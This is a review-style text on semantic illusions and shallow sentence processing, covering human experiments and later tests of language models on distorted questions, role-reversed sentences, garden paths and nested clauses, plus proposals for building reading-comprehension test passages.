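A demanding sentence leaves a reader less capacity for checking individual words. Sanford, Sanford and colleagues (2005) studied this in *Depth of lexical-semantic processing and sentential load* with text-change tests, in which people read a text twice and a word might change the second time. They compared *The child who talked to the psychologist had hurt the woman* with the harder *The child who the psychologist talked to had hurt the woman*. In either sentence, "talked" might become "spoke" or "listened". Readers noticed fewer changes in the harder sentences.

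Two further experiments made sentences harder by giving the reader another character to keep track of. The harder version mentioned a professor whom "the student" had recently met, while the easier version said "I" instead of "the student". Readers again noticed fewer changes in the harder version. They still understood these sentences, so the misses did not come from a general breakdown in comprehension. The effect was local, appearing at the verb inside the difficult clause.

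Focus helps readers most with detecting close changes, such as "hat" to "cap", but Sanford and colleagues found a different pattern for difficulty, so difficulty does not seem to be simply the opposite of focus. According to Bohan, they tentatively suggested that difficulty reduces detection in general by making the memory of a word less accessible. If so, readers might analyse the word adequately but fail to recall it when they compare the two versions.

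Bohan therefore tested load with words that make no sense in context, which readers can notice without comparing the text to an earlier one. Sixty students answered questions about short news stories. One question asked about the difficulties of officials who must negotiate the demands of the hostages, although hijackers make the demands. A phrase about the officials' duty to passengers came before this error in the harder version and after it in the easier version. Each student saw eight errors, four in each version.

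In total, the students noticed 40 percent of the errors in the easier questions and 31 percent in the harder ones. While answering the questions, they noticed only 10 percent in either version. The difference arose later, when they reread some of the stories to look for errors and found another 30 percent in the easier questions but only 21 percent in the harder ones. The experiment thus shows that difficulty hampers a deliberate search, but it doesn't show the same for ordinary reading, because students noticed so few errors while answering that an effect would have been hard to see.

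In a follow-up with eye tracking, Bohan had 24 students read passages with seven extra words either just before the error or in an earlier sentence. The students noticed 30 percent of the errors in the harder passages and 34 percent in the easier ones, a difference that could easily be chance. *Degrees of processing and memory load*, an early conference abstract by Bohan, Sanford and Newlands, had reported a far larger effect, with people recognising 97 percent of errors under low load and only 52 percent under high load. Given the later results, that gap probably overstates the effect of a few extra words.

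The length of a text may also affect how closely people read it. In 1982, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein found that people detected more contradictions in one-paragraph texts than in three-paragraph texts, even when they knew to look for them.

### The question a reader expects

Readers adapt to the questions they expect, as Swets and colleagues found with sentences like the one about the maid and the princess. In 2020, Tan and Foltz repeated their experiment with Chinese learners of English. The type of question again affected reading times, and the learners also read ambiguous sentences faster than clear ones.

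The same thing happens with another kind of ambiguity. *Every boy climbed a tree* can mean that all the boys climbed the same tree, but most people imagine several trees. In a 2013 experiment by Dwivedi, the next sentence began either "The tree was" or "The trees were". Readers who expected no questions read both at the same speed. When the experimenter asked how many trees the boys had climbed, readers slowed down at "The tree was", which conflicted with the meaning they preferred. Apparently they worked out the number of trees only when they needed to know it.

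In 2016, Logačev and Vasishth reanalysed the data of Swets and colleagues with computational models. They concluded that readers rarely, if ever, leave the ambiguity unresolved, and that doing so explains only a minority of their wrong answers. The finding that the questions readers expect affect how fast they read is therefore better supported than the explanation that they leave the ambiguity unresolved.

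Questions themselves can also cause errors. Bader and Meng had German speakers judge whether a sentence was plausible and name who did what in it. People sometimes judged the plausibility correctly but got the roles wrong. They needed the roles to judge plausibility, so they had probably understood the sentence and then lost track of the roles before they answered.

The form of the task affects how closely people read, even when the content stays the same. Erickson and Mattson found fewer illusions when they turned questions into statements. This had several possible causes, one being that people have to retrieve the answer to a question from memory. A 2007 study by Büttner showed that retrieval doesn't fully explain the gap. In its first experiment, people missed 47.5 percent of errors in questions and 31.3 percent in statements they had to judge as true or false. When Büttner offered two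 answers to choose from, people still missed more errors in questions (43.9 percent) than in statements (29.9 percent). Having to answer a question seems to distract people from checking it.

Ferreira and Yang (2019), in *The Problem of Comprehension in Psycholinguistics*, argue that experimenters have paid too little attention to what affects how closely participants read. Participants often read dull, unconnected sentences, answer an occasional easy question and never learn whether they were right, so their minds may wander. People normally spend longer on rare words than on common ones. This difference disappears when their minds wander, and it grows when they proofread. Difficult questions make people reread more, but do not make them read more slowly the first time. Rereading appears to help, because people who cannot look back make more errors on comprehension questions.

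### Warnings and instructions

People miss fewer errors when they have time and know that accuracy matters. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues told one group to be accurate and gave them no time limit, and told another to be both fast and accurate. The first group missed 18.3 percent of the errors and the second missed 32.9 percent. The researchers concluded that readers partly control how deeply they process a text.

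Kamas and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They told some people only to look for distorted questions and others to answer the questions too. The people who only looked for distorted questions responded correctly to 62 percent of them, compared with 40 percent for the others, but they also rejected more intact questions. The analysis showed that they were more willing to object but no better at telling distorted questions from intact ones.

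What people notice without a warning is harder to measure. Bohan had 21 students read passages while an eye tracker ran, and told them nothing about errors. Afterwards, they said they had noticed 39 percent of the errors. In an earlier experiment with the same set of passages, students who knew to report errors had noticed 49.7 percent. But the unwarned students had to remember their reactions to passages scattered among about a hundred, and the questionnaire pointed out each error before asking whether they had noticed it. Bohan suspected that hindsight had inflated the 39 percent, so the warning's true effect may be larger than these figures suggest.

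A warning also does little if people are busy with another task. In Bohan's experiment on load, students noticed few errors while answering questions, even though they had seen an example of an error before they began, in a story that described Dolly, the cloned sheep, as a cow.

### Money and the format of the answers

If people miss errors because they don't care enough, paying them for correct answers should help. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this in two experiments with more than 600 students, using the same mixture of 20 distorted and 20 intact multiple-choice questions as before. One group earned 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. A second group earned or lost 15 cents per answer, and a third had no money at stake. Choosing "don't know" cost nothing, and the maximum bonus was €12.

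In the first of these experiments, the average number of illusory answers fell from 9.58 out of 20 without a bonus to 8.93 with the small one and 8.05 with the large one. In the second, it fell from 8.24 to 7.49 with either bonus, but the trend was not statistically significant. In the combined data, the drop from 8.92 to 7.78 was small but statistically significant. The researchers calculated that they had paid about €4 per participant to prevent one illusory answer.

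Even that small improvement may not reflect closer reading. Students correctly rejected 8.75 distorted questions without a bonus and 9.13 with the large one, and their total number of correct answers did not reliably change. They chose "don't know" more often, which protected their earnings. Speckmann and Unkelbach concluded that lack of motivation explains little of the illusion. However, the stakes were modest, and all the students knew that some questions had no answer, which left less room for a bonus to have an effect.

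The order of the answers made little difference. In their second experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 200 online participants the answers either in a fixed order or shuffled for each question. Illusory answers averaged 10.89 out of 20 with the fixed order and 10.15 with the shuffled one, too small a gap to suggest that people had merely learned to pick the top option. Ignorance was not the main cause of the illusory answers, since their rate fell only from 54 to 52 percent when the researchers excluded questions about facts that a participant did not know.

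Making the print harder to read has a more mixed effect. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz (2008) showed people questions in a clear or a difficult font. With the difficult font, fewer people answered "two" to the question about Moses, but fewer also gave the right answer to a question that contained no error. In both cases, they relied less on the first answer that came to mind.

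### Differences between readers

Some people are consistently better at catching errors. Hannon and Daneman (2001) tested participants' working memory and, separately, how efficiently they could retrieve and use knowledge. People who did poorly on the knowledge test had particular trouble noticing wrong words that were close in meaning to the right ones. People with a larger working memory were better at catching the wrong word when the context strongly supported it.

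Reading skill also affects how closely people read. In 2004, the same researchers measured this skill with a standard comprehension test, the Nelson-Denny, and found that good readers were especially likely to notice phrases that contradict themselves, such as "tranquilising stimulants". Weaker readers relied more on the general situation and less on how the words combined. A later eye-tracking study repeated the finding, but it came from the same group.

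A larger working memory does not always help readers. Von der Malsburg and Vasishth tracked the eyes of people reading ambiguous Spanish sentences. Readers with a smaller working memory more often left the ambiguity unresolved, while those with a larger one more often settled on an interpretation and then had to revise it when it turned out to be wrong. Paape and colleagues studied German versions of sentences like *No head injury is too trivial to be ignored* and found no effect of working memory, though readers' world knowledge did influence their answers. How much a reader's abilities matter seems to depend on the kind of detail they are reading.

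### What readers have just seen

Having just reviewed the correct fact is evidently not enough to make people check a question against it. In experiments by Reder and Kusbit, participants answered faster and more accurately overall after studying the relevant facts, but they still missed the error in 31 percent of the distorted questions, compared with 35 percent when they had not studied the facts. The researchers found no specific improvement in catching distortions.

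People miss more errors, however, after learning to associate the wrong name with the topic. Van Oostendorp and Kok had people memorise pairs that linked words from a sentence to the wrong name that would later appear in it. Misses rose from 17 to 32 percent for more distant substitutes and from 30 to 44 percent for close ones. Kamas and colleagues helped readers by first asking a question that drew attention to a difference between the right and wrong terms. People then fell for 30 percent of the distorted questions, compared with 42 percent after an irrelevant question. Each of these results comes from a single experiment.

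*Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions* (Hsu and Kaiser, 2025) reports three studies that tested whether an unrelated mistake, such as a missing word or a typo, puts readers on their guard. The extra mistake seemed to distract people from the wrong word instead of alerting them to it, and there was no clear sign that noticing it made them read more deeply. This fits poorly with the idea that any difficulty makes people more careful, which the experiments with fonts might suggest. No other group appears to have repeated the comparison yet.

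### A loose theory and useful measurements

Good-enough processing could explain many of these results, but few studies have tested the theory directly. Frances found 531 works that cited the 2002 paper by Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro. Most mentioned the theory as background or used it to explain results after the fact. Only 21 tested its claims directly in healthy adults.

Frances found the best support for the claims that people leave some ambiguities unresolved and that the task affects how deeply they read. The evidence that readers rely on rules of thumb was weaker. People do tend to assume that the first noun in a sentence names the one who acts, but it is unclear which other rules they use or when.

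Frances also judged the theory too vague to be falsifiable. It does not specify what counts as deep processing, or how readers decide that a task requires it. If people read more closely than expected, a supporter can always reply that the task demanded it. Qian and colleagues recorded brain responses at the point where a misleading sentence forces readers to revise their first interpretation. The responses were just as strong when people later answered wrongly as when they answered correctly, which the researchers took as evidence against good-enough processing. But people were more likely to make a mistake when the misreading was plausible, and Frances counts that as support for the idea that readers use rules of thumb.

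The review cannot establish how reliable the individual factors are, because it covers only studies that cite the 2002 paper. It therefore leaves out the older experiments on Moses, the survivors and emphasis, which supply much of the evidence. Those experiments measured how often people missed an error under different conditions, and their results hold even if the theory does not explain them.

If all the altered words are distant substitutes in the main clauses of short sentences, even a careless reader may catch them, and the test will reveal little. Putting close substitutes in subordinate clauses makes the test harder without changing the facts involved. A comparison between two groups of readers also means little if their instructions differed, because instructions alone changed the miss rate by almost 15 percentage points in the study by van Jaarsveld and colleagues.

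The established factors can also help validate new material. Before relying on a new set of errors, Bohan checked that detection fell in harder sentences and rose with emphasis, as it had for the classic illusions. If the new items had shown neither pattern, they might have been measuring something else, such as gaps in people's knowledge. Factors that several groups have confirmed are best for this purpose.

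| Factor | Effect on readers | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word resembles the right one or suits the situation | More misses | Strong: several groups, in English and Dutch |
| Grammar emphasises the detail | Fewer misses | Strong: French and English, with both false statements and text changes |
| Capitals or bold type on the detail | Fewer misses | Good, but partly due to greater readiness to report errors |
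| Difficult sentence | More misses | Moderate: several text-change experiments, but only one clear result of two in Bohan's thesis |
| Longer text | More missed contradictions | Weak: one study |
| Detailed questions expected | Slower, more thorough reading of ambiguous sentences | Good: confirmed in second-language readers and with another kind of ambiguity |
| Answering a question instead of judging a statement | More misses | Good: two experiments by Büttner, consistent with earlier work |
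| Instruction to be accurate or look for errors | Fewer misses, sometimes more false alarms | Good for detection; disputed for sensitivity |
| Payment for correct answers | Slightly fewer illusory answers, more skipped questions | Moderate: two large experiments, only one significant alone |
| Multiple-choice answers | Illusion persists; order of answers has little effect | Good for persistence: four experiments by one group; order tested once |
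| Difficult font | Fewer illusory answers, but fewer correct answers to intact questions | Limited: one paper with two experiments |
| Better reading skill | Fewer misses | Moderate: repeated, but by the same group |
| Larger working memory | Fewer misses in some tasks, no benefit in others | Mixed |
| Correct facts studied beforehand | Little or no change in misses | Moderate: several experiments by one group |
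| Typo or missing word nearby | More misses | Limited: three studies in one report |

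## Giving language models the same sentence tests

Researchers have given language models several of the psychologists' tests, nearly always one sentence at a time. The results changed quickly with new models. OpenAI's models went from missing most errors in distorted questions to catching most of them. But GPT-5, a much later model, still gave many wrong answers to questions about sentences with misleading grammar unless it reasoned at length.

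### Distorted questions, from GPT-3 to GPT-4

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Because the famous questions might have been in the models' training data, the researchers had freelancers who did not know the hypothesis write 50 new ones. One was about which artist designed the Sagrada Familia, "located in Madrid". The tempting answer is Antoni Gaudí, but the church is in Barcelona. Whenever a model gave the tempting answer, the researchers reset it and asked where the church is. They counted the first answer as an illusion only if the model then correctly answered Barcelona.

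The smaller, earlier models seldom answered well enough to be fooled. About half of one small GPT-3 model's answers were nonsense or showed that it lacked the knowledge. A late and much more capable version of GPT-3 fell for 72 percent of the illusions and caught 18 percent, while people fell for 64 percent and caught 26 percent. ChatGPT caught 74 percent and GPT-4 caught 88 percent. The illusion thus became more common and then rarer as models became more capable, since a model has to know who designed the church before it can overlook the wrong city.

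GPT-3, the older model, did much better with help. When the researchers told it to think carefully and check the question for invalid assumptions, it fell for only 28 percent of the illusions and caught 54 percent. Showing it ten or more other distorted questions with their solutions raised the share it caught to over 64 percent.

But all 50 questions were distorted, so a model that objected to every question would have got a perfect score. The experiment therefore cannot separate sensitivity from response bias, and some of the improvement may come from a greater readiness to object. The comparison with people is also uneven. The paper describes the knowledge check only for the models, so some of the people who answered "Gaudí" may not have known where the church is.

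Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, did include intact questions. They took trivia questions from Hannon and Daneman's 2001 study and ran each one 1,000 times on a January 2023 version of ChatGPT. One intact question asked which comic strip features Snoopy, a black and white dog. The distorted versions called Snoopy a cat, a close substitute, or a mouse, a distant one. They instructed the model to answer the question, or to say "wrong" if it noticed an error, and gave it an example of an error.

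ChatGPT almost never objected to an intact question, but it reported only 13 percent of the close substitutes and 17 percent of the distant ones. In the original study, people responded correctly to more than half of the questions with close substitutes and about two thirds of those with distant ones. ChatGPT did worse than people here but better than people in the experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues, although the two teams tested models from the same family at about the same time.

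The response format may explain much of this difference. Hagendorff and colleagues accepted any reply that recognised the problem, while Cai and colleagues wanted the model to say "wrong" instead of answering. The freelancers' errors may also have been easier to spot than errors psychologists chose to fool people. A detection rate means little without a description of how the model had to report the error.

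Cai and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT overlooks errors much as people do, because it noticed more errors when the substituted word was distant in meaning from the correct one than when it was close. The difference was four percentage points, and it was no longer significant when they left out the questions that earlier papers had printed as examples. Vicuna, a smaller open model, reported only about 2 percent of errors of either kind.

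These models are now outdated, and there is no known Moses-type test of a model released in 2026. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that researchers have not widely explored semantic illusions in language models. It uses "semantic illusion" more broadly, for any wrong answer from a model that can correctly answer the same or an equivalent question without further training.

A related test checks whether a model notices an odd word in its own reply. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) interrupts an answer, replaces every occurrence of one word with an unrelated word, and lets the model continue. Other models then judge whether the reply remarks on the odd word, states that somebody swapped it, still answers the question correctly, or becomes incoherent. Separate judgments are useful because a model can answer correctly without mentioning the problem, as a person might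 when answering the gist of a question. But people seldom miss an unrelated substitute, so this test is probably easier than the one with Snoopy the cat.

### Sentences that reverse the roles

Cai and colleagues also tested sentences with nouns in the wrong roles. They gave ChatGPT *The mother gave the candle the daughter* and asked whether the daughter had received something. Literally, the candle received the daughter, but 92 percent of the time ChatGPT read sentences like this as if the daughter had received the candle. For sentences like *The mother gave the daughter to the candle*, the figure was 56 percent.

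People show the same difference. This fits the theory of rational inference, in which readers correct an implausible sentence to what its writer probably meant. A writer is more likely to leave out "to" by accident than to insert it, so an implausible sentence without "to" looks more like a slip than one with it. Vicuna showed no reliable difference between the two constructions.

In *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*, Asami and Sugawara (2024) built a much larger set of such sentences, called GELP ("good-enough language processing"). They started with plausible sentences such as *The boy kicked the ball* and swapped the nouns to produce *The ball kicked the boy*. Each sentence comes with two statements, one that follows from it and one that reverses the roles. The dataset covers eight constructions, including actives, passives and several ways of saying that someone gave something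 to someone else or made something for them.

Each of the eight constructions has 80 plausible sentences and an implausible version of each. Every sentence comes with two statements, which makes 8 × 80 × 2 × 2 = 2,560 items. Asami and Sugawara made three sets of this size, 7,680 items in total, to vary the load on memory. In the first set the sentence stands alone, and in the others they joined it to one or two unrelated clauses, as in *The girl bought the cup and the ball kicked the boy*.

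A group of 304 native English speakers answered the statements as yes-or-no questions, each shown after its sentence had disappeared. Plausibility made little difference, with 87.9 percent correct for plausible sentences and 85.4 percent for implausible ones. Memory load had a larger effect, with accuracy falling from 92.8 percent for one clause to 80.9 percent for three.

People answered 96.7 percent of questions correctly when the right answer was "yes", but only 76.5 percent when it was "no". A "no" question repeats the words of the sentence in different roles, so someone who remembers the words but not who did what will tend to say "yes". They would make this mistake whether or not the event was plausible, which may be why plausibility mattered so little.

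The 24 models in this study were all versions of BERT, an older kind of model that classifies text instead of writing replies. The standard version was right on 69.2 percent of the items. Like people, it did very well when the answer was "yes". When the answer was "no", it was right on 83.3 percent of simple active sentences and 43.5 percent of passives. On sentences with three nouns, like the one about the mother, the daughter and the candle, it was right 7 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for people. Guessing would have been right about 50 percent of the time, so the model must have been answering "yes" almost whenever the words matched.

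Much of this weakness seems to have come from the training data. After Asami and Sugawara added 800 training examples similar to the difficult constructions, the model's agreement with people's answers rose from 74.3 to 84.3 percent. The BERT results are weak evidence about current models, but researchers later used the dataset to test newer ones.

### Arithmetic between the words

People rely more on plausibility when their minds are busy. Lengthening the sentences in GELP had not made models do the same, so Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, gave the models a second task. They inserted the pieces of a sum, such as 5 + 6 = x5633, between the words of the longest GELP sentences, so that *The cocktail blended the bartender* became *The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender x5633*. The model then had to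 say whether the bartender blended the cocktail, and the correct answer is "no".

Each model answered the questions under three conditions:

- In the single task, it read the sentence without any arithmetic.
- In the noisy single task, it read the sentence with the sums in it, but the prompt told it to ignore them.
- In the dual task, it read the same text as in the noisy task, wrote out the answers to the sums and then answered the question. The prompt told it to put the sums first.

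Comparing the dual task with the noisy one shows whether solving the sums has an effect beyond that of the clutter they add to the sentence. The sums ranged from two one-digit numbers to three 30-digit numbers.

Emura and Sugawara wanted to know whether the second task does more damage to implausible sentences than to plausible ones. For each item and task, they first calculated how much plausibility helped:

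Δ(task) = accuracy on plausible version − accuracy on implausible version

Then they compared the dual task with each of the others:

D(single) = Δ(dual) − Δ(single)

D(noisy) = Δ(dual) − Δ(noisy)

D is called a difference-in-differences. If the sums make both versions harder to the same degree, Δ stays the same and D is zero. A positive D means the model relies more on plausibility when it also has to calculate.

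They excluded any construction that a model handled correctly less than 80 percent of the time in the single task, which removed two of the eight constructions for every model. They also dropped trials in which the model got the sum wrong, so that a model could not do well by skipping the arithmetic.

GPT-4o showed the expected shift in four of the six remaining constructions, where its accuracy on implausible sentences was lower in the dual task than in either of the other conditions. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini showed a similar shift that was statistically significant but tiny, because their accuracy stayed close to 100 percent in every condition. The other four models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3, generally did worse when the sums appeared in the text. Having to solve the sums made no clear further difference, so the jumbled input alone seems to have lowered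 their accuracy.

The three models that shifted made most of their mistakes on sentences like *The chef sent the friend to the gift*, and GPT-4o often failed on passives too. Removing the small grammatical words from *The bartender was blended by the cocktail* leaves "bartender", "blend" and "cocktail", which suggest an ordinary event. Emura and Sugawara concluded that under load the models relied on the order of the main words and on what usually happens. People can make the same mistake with *The dog was bitten by the man*, taking it to mean that the dog bit the man.

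The researchers also ran a small version of the experiment with people, using only the easiest sums. The table shows the share of correct answers and the advantage of plausible sentences, which they calculated from the unrounded shares.

| Task | Plausible | Implausible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.025 |
| Noisy single | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.035 |
| Dual | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.064 |

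The gap was 0.039 larger in the dual task than in the single task, and 0.029 larger than in the noisy task. Both differences are in the expected direction, but only 14 of the 33 participants met the criteria for inclusion, and Emura and Sugawara did not run significance tests on such a small sample. People also saw the sentence one word at a time, while the models had the whole text in their input.

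It is unclear whether the second task uses up a limited resource in a model, as it does in a person. The model writes out a series of sums between reading the sentence and answering the question, and is told that the sums matter more. Either the intervening sums or that instruction could change its answers without any shortage of capacity. Emura and Sugawara acknowledge that other prompts or baselines might give different results, and they cannot explain why GPT-4o shifted and GPT-4.1 did not.

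### Comparisons that make no sense

Some sentences sound fine until a reader tries to work out what they mean. *More people have been to Russia than I have* seems to compare two numbers, but "than I have" does not supply one. Linguists call this a comparative illusion. Cong and Rayz (2025), in *Language models demonstrate the good-enough processing seen in humans*, tested models on three versions of such a sentence:

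- *More Brazilians made sandwiches than Americans did* is a sound comparison.
- *More Brazilians made sandwiches than the Americans did* is a strong illusion, which people often accept.
- *More Brazilians made sandwiches than the American did* is a weak illusion, which people accept less readily.

In this study, GPT-4o-mini rated how acceptable such sentences were from 1 to 7. Its average ratings were 5.55 for the sound comparisons, 5.50 for the strong illusions and 5.10 for the weak ones. People in an earlier study gave ratings of roughly 6.5, 5.5 and 4.5. The order is the same, but people clearly preferred the sound comparisons to the strong illusions, while the model rated the two almost the same.

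Cong and Rayz then tested 24 people and GPT-4o-mini by asking who had made fewer sandwiches, with "None of the above" as one of the options. After the strong illusions, people chose "The Americans", the phrase used in the sentence, 90.7 percent of the time and the model chose it 88.9 percent of the time. After the weak ones, people chose "The American" 93.4 percent of the time and the model 75 percent. Neither chose "None of the above" often. Cong and Rayz take this as evidence of good-enough processing in both. But the question assumes that somebody made fewer sandwiches, so a reader who noticed the problem could still have picked the phrase that matched the sentence.

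Models looked less human when measured by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a word. An expected word has a low surprisal. Cong and Rayz measured surprisal at the word "did" in several older and mostly small open models. On average, "did" was less surprising in the strong illusions than in the sound comparisons, the reverse of people's preference. This may be because "did" is more common after "the Americans" than after "Americans". The ratings and the surprisals also came from different models, so the disagreement may be due to the models as much as to the measures.

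In *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023) had already found that no single model or measure consistently matched human behaviour on such illusions.

### Garden paths and nested clauses

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) made the broadest comparison of people and models, in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*. They tested people and 31 models on seven kinds of difficult sentence, each paired with a clearer version. Each person saw only one test sentence, word by word, and had five seconds to answer a question about it.

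The newest model tested was GPT-5, which is well behind current models. OpenAI did not allow users to turn off its reasoning, so the researchers compared its low and high reasoning settings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the difficult versions and the change, in percentage points, when GPT-5 reasoned more.

| Example | People | GPT-5, low reasoning | Change with high reasoning |
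|---|---|---|---|
| *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods* | 13.3 | 32 | +55 |
| *The complex houses married soldiers* | 18.5 | 45 | +36 |
| *The policeman saw the lights were off* | 29.7 | 45 | +47 |
| *The chef hired last month worked overtime* | 41.7 | 65 | +29 |
| *No head injury is too trivial to be ignored* | 28.0 | 83 | −1 |
| *The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat* | 32.3 | 98 | 0 |
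| *The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain* | 36.9 | 100 | −1 |

The first four are garden-path sentences. With low reasoning, GPT-5 averaged 46.8 percent on these and 93.7 percent on the other three. People found both groups hard, averaging 25.8 and 32.4 percent. With high reasoning, GPT-5 reached 88.9 percent over all seven.

Amouyal and colleagues suggest that the other three structures mainly strain working memory, which models have plenty of, while garden-path sentences require the reader to drop a mistaken interpretation. They say this conjecture still needs testing.

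The scores on the deer sentence need careful interpretation, because people got only 19.1 percent right even on the clear version, *The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted*. Most of them either answered that the man hunted the deer or ran out of time to answer. The misleading word order can therefore explain only about six percentage points of their error rate. The rest may come from a sensible guess that a man hunting near a deer is hunting that deer. GPT-5 scored lower on the clear version than on the misleading one, so its poor result here is not evidence of a lingering misreading.

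Raw accuracy can also make weak models look better than they are. The tiny Qwen-0.6B averaged 47.7 percent, well above people's 28.3 percent, but guessing on yes-or-no questions would yield about the same score. People scored far below chance because they were consistently drawn to the wrong answer. Comparing accuracy on the difficult sentences with accuracy on clearer versions is more informative. Weak models did badly on both versions, and the strongest often did equally well on both. Only models in between reliably did worse on the difficult version, as people do.

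*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests models on much more deeply nested sentences. Its benchmark has 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses. The simplest are like *The cat that the dog chased meowed*. Half the sentences are plausible, and the others pair people, animals or vehicles with the wrong actions, as in *The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail*. The 9,720 questions are about who did what, how many characters there are and what led to what.

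Without extended reasoning, the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 fell from about 80 percent with one nested clause to between 24 and 52 percent with six. Plausibility made little difference with one or two clauses, but with more clauses the models did better on plausible sentences, by an average of more than nine percentage points with six. The gap was far larger on some questions. On the easiest questions about sentences with six nested clauses, such as what a particular character did, Claude got 80.9 percent right for plausible sentences and 43 percent for implausible ones.

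Reasoning nearly closed that gap, raising Claude's scores to 94.6 and 91.9 percent. Gemini and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, so reasoning does not always reduce a model's reliance on plausibility. In one case Gemini did not give the answer that the grammar required and wrote that "no one in this sentence directly reads rights to the mailman", although in the sentence a teacher did.

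Plausibility could also lower accuracy. When asked about the consequences of a character's involvement, the models without extended reasoning were right 20.4 percent of the time for implausible sentences and 14.8 percent for plausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues think familiar events led the models to choose a likely consequence instead of the one in the sentence.

The plausible and implausible sentences contain different words, which complicates the comparison. Many of the implausible ones combine awkward verbs such as "trumpeted at" and "echolocated", and these may be harder to separate regardless of their meaning.

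Madhusudan and colleagues contrast the models' steady decline with people's irregular results. For plausible sentences, people's accuracy was 83, 67, 39 and 72 percent with one, two, three and four nested clauses. These figures come from a pilot with 24 volunteers and eight sentences, one for each combination of depth and plausibility. Three people answered six questions about each sentence, so each percentage is based on 18 answers. The rise from 39 to 72 percent may mean only that one sentence was easier than the other.

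### Familiar items and missing evidence

The test may have been in a model's training data. The question about Moses has appeared in psychology papers since 1981, usually next to an explanation of the trick, and a model that has learned the explanation can answer correctly without checking the name. Researchers can remove published examples from the analysis, as Cai and colleagues did, or write new questions, as Hagendorff and colleagues did. But those new questions have been public for years, so later models may have been trained on them.

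New questions do not fully solve the problem either, because a model can learn the format. GPT-3 caught more than three times as many illusions after seeing ten or more examples, none of which contained the answer to the question being asked. A current model trained on a lot of text about trick questions might recognise a new one by its style and look for the error. It could then do well on the test and still miss the same kind of error in an ordinary document, where nothing suggests a trick.

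A single sentence also differs from supplied evidence, and distorted questions include no passage at all. Role reversals are closer to supplied evidence. *The boy kicked the ball* and *The ball kicked the boy* call for opposite answers to the same question, so a model that answers "yes" to both has read the roles shallowly in the sense defined earlier. However, the published accuracies are averages, so they do not show how often a model gave the same answer to both versions.

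Even then, the sentence conflicts only with a general expectation about boys and balls, not with a particular fact the model has stored. The event it describes is usually absurd, and the question comes right after the sentence and is directly about the altered part. An error in a contract or a medical note is more likely to be a wrong but believable date or dose, surrounded by pages of correct text.

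*When Context Misleads* (2026) goes beyond single sentences, testing models on Dutch texts with words such as "again", which make sense only if the event has happened before. When a text was incoherent, an earlier matching word interfered with how the models handled it, even though their internal states carried information about whether the text was coherent. But the study tests whether models detect that a text is coherent, not whether they take a specific answer from it. None of these experiments gives a model a believable passage that contradicts a fact the model has learned and then asks for that fact.

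## Writing passages that show whether a model has read them

To make test passages, the tester has to choose where the facts come from, write an intact passage, change it one detail at a time and check the results for faults. The set of six versions described below is a proposal. Researchers have published tests that use most of these changes, but usually on different texts, and no study seems to have applied all six to the same passage.

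### Choosing the facts

A model can't have learned an invented fact in training. Basmov and colleagues used single sentences about imaginary subjects such as the Zogloxians. *RepLiQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024) used full documents, which are closer to what people give models in practice. A contractor hired 80 to 90 people to write the 17,954 documents, which describe imaginary people and events and are each about 1,000 words long. Other workers wrote five questions about each document after seeing only a summary of it. About 20 percent of the questions had no answer in the full text, so the collection also tests whether models detect that a detail is missing.

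Every model Monteiro and colleagues compared did better on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with passages from Wikipedia, than on the invented documents. They took this as a hint that models rely on memory. But the two sets of questions also differ in style and probably in difficulty, so memory may explain only part of the gap.

Invented documents also don't stay unseen for long. Monteiro and colleagues released their documents in five parts to delay their use in training, and treated the first part as possibly leaked once they had sent it to the companies that run the models. The last part came out in June 2025, so current models may have been trained on the whole collection. A tester who needs unseen text now has to write it or use real, unpublished documents.

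Altered versions of well-known facts can test whether a model answers from the passage or from memory, which invented facts cannot do, but they make errors harder to interpret. Basmov and colleagues found that about 93 percent of their models' errors on plain statements that contradicted common knowledge were refusals to answer, and only 7 percent were answers from memory. A model that declines to answer when a passage says Germany's current currency is the Deutsche Mark may have read the sentence closely and judged it unreliable.

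Newer models also have trouble with altered facts, but they don't always refuse to answer. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, asked 39 open models the same 791 questions with an original passage and with a version altered to contradict real-world knowledge. Google's Gemma-4-31B gave the answer in the passage 85.5 percent of the time with the originals and 42.1 percent with the altered versions. It refused only 13.3 percent of the time with the altered versions, so most of its failures were wrong answers rather than refusals. No model got more than 54.2 percent right with the altered versions.

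Web pages are the most realistic source of passages but give the tester the least control. For *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) built DRUID, a collection based on 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites. They searched the web for each claim, kept the highest-ranked paragraphs, and had two people judge whether each paragraph supported or refuted the claim. Half of the paragraphs had no clear position or lacked the information to settle the claim. Tests with artificial passages usually omit such evidence.

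Artificial passages also conflict with a model's memory more often than real ones do. In one widely used artificial collection, 97.4 percent of the passages that supported a claim contradicted what the small model Llama 3.1 8B had answered without them. In DRUID, the figure was 58.1 percent. Even that is probably higher than in ordinary use, because fact-checkers choose doubtful claims and a small model knows less than a large one. The two models tested, both now old, sometimes moved away from an artificial passage's verdict after reading it, but rarely did so with real passages.

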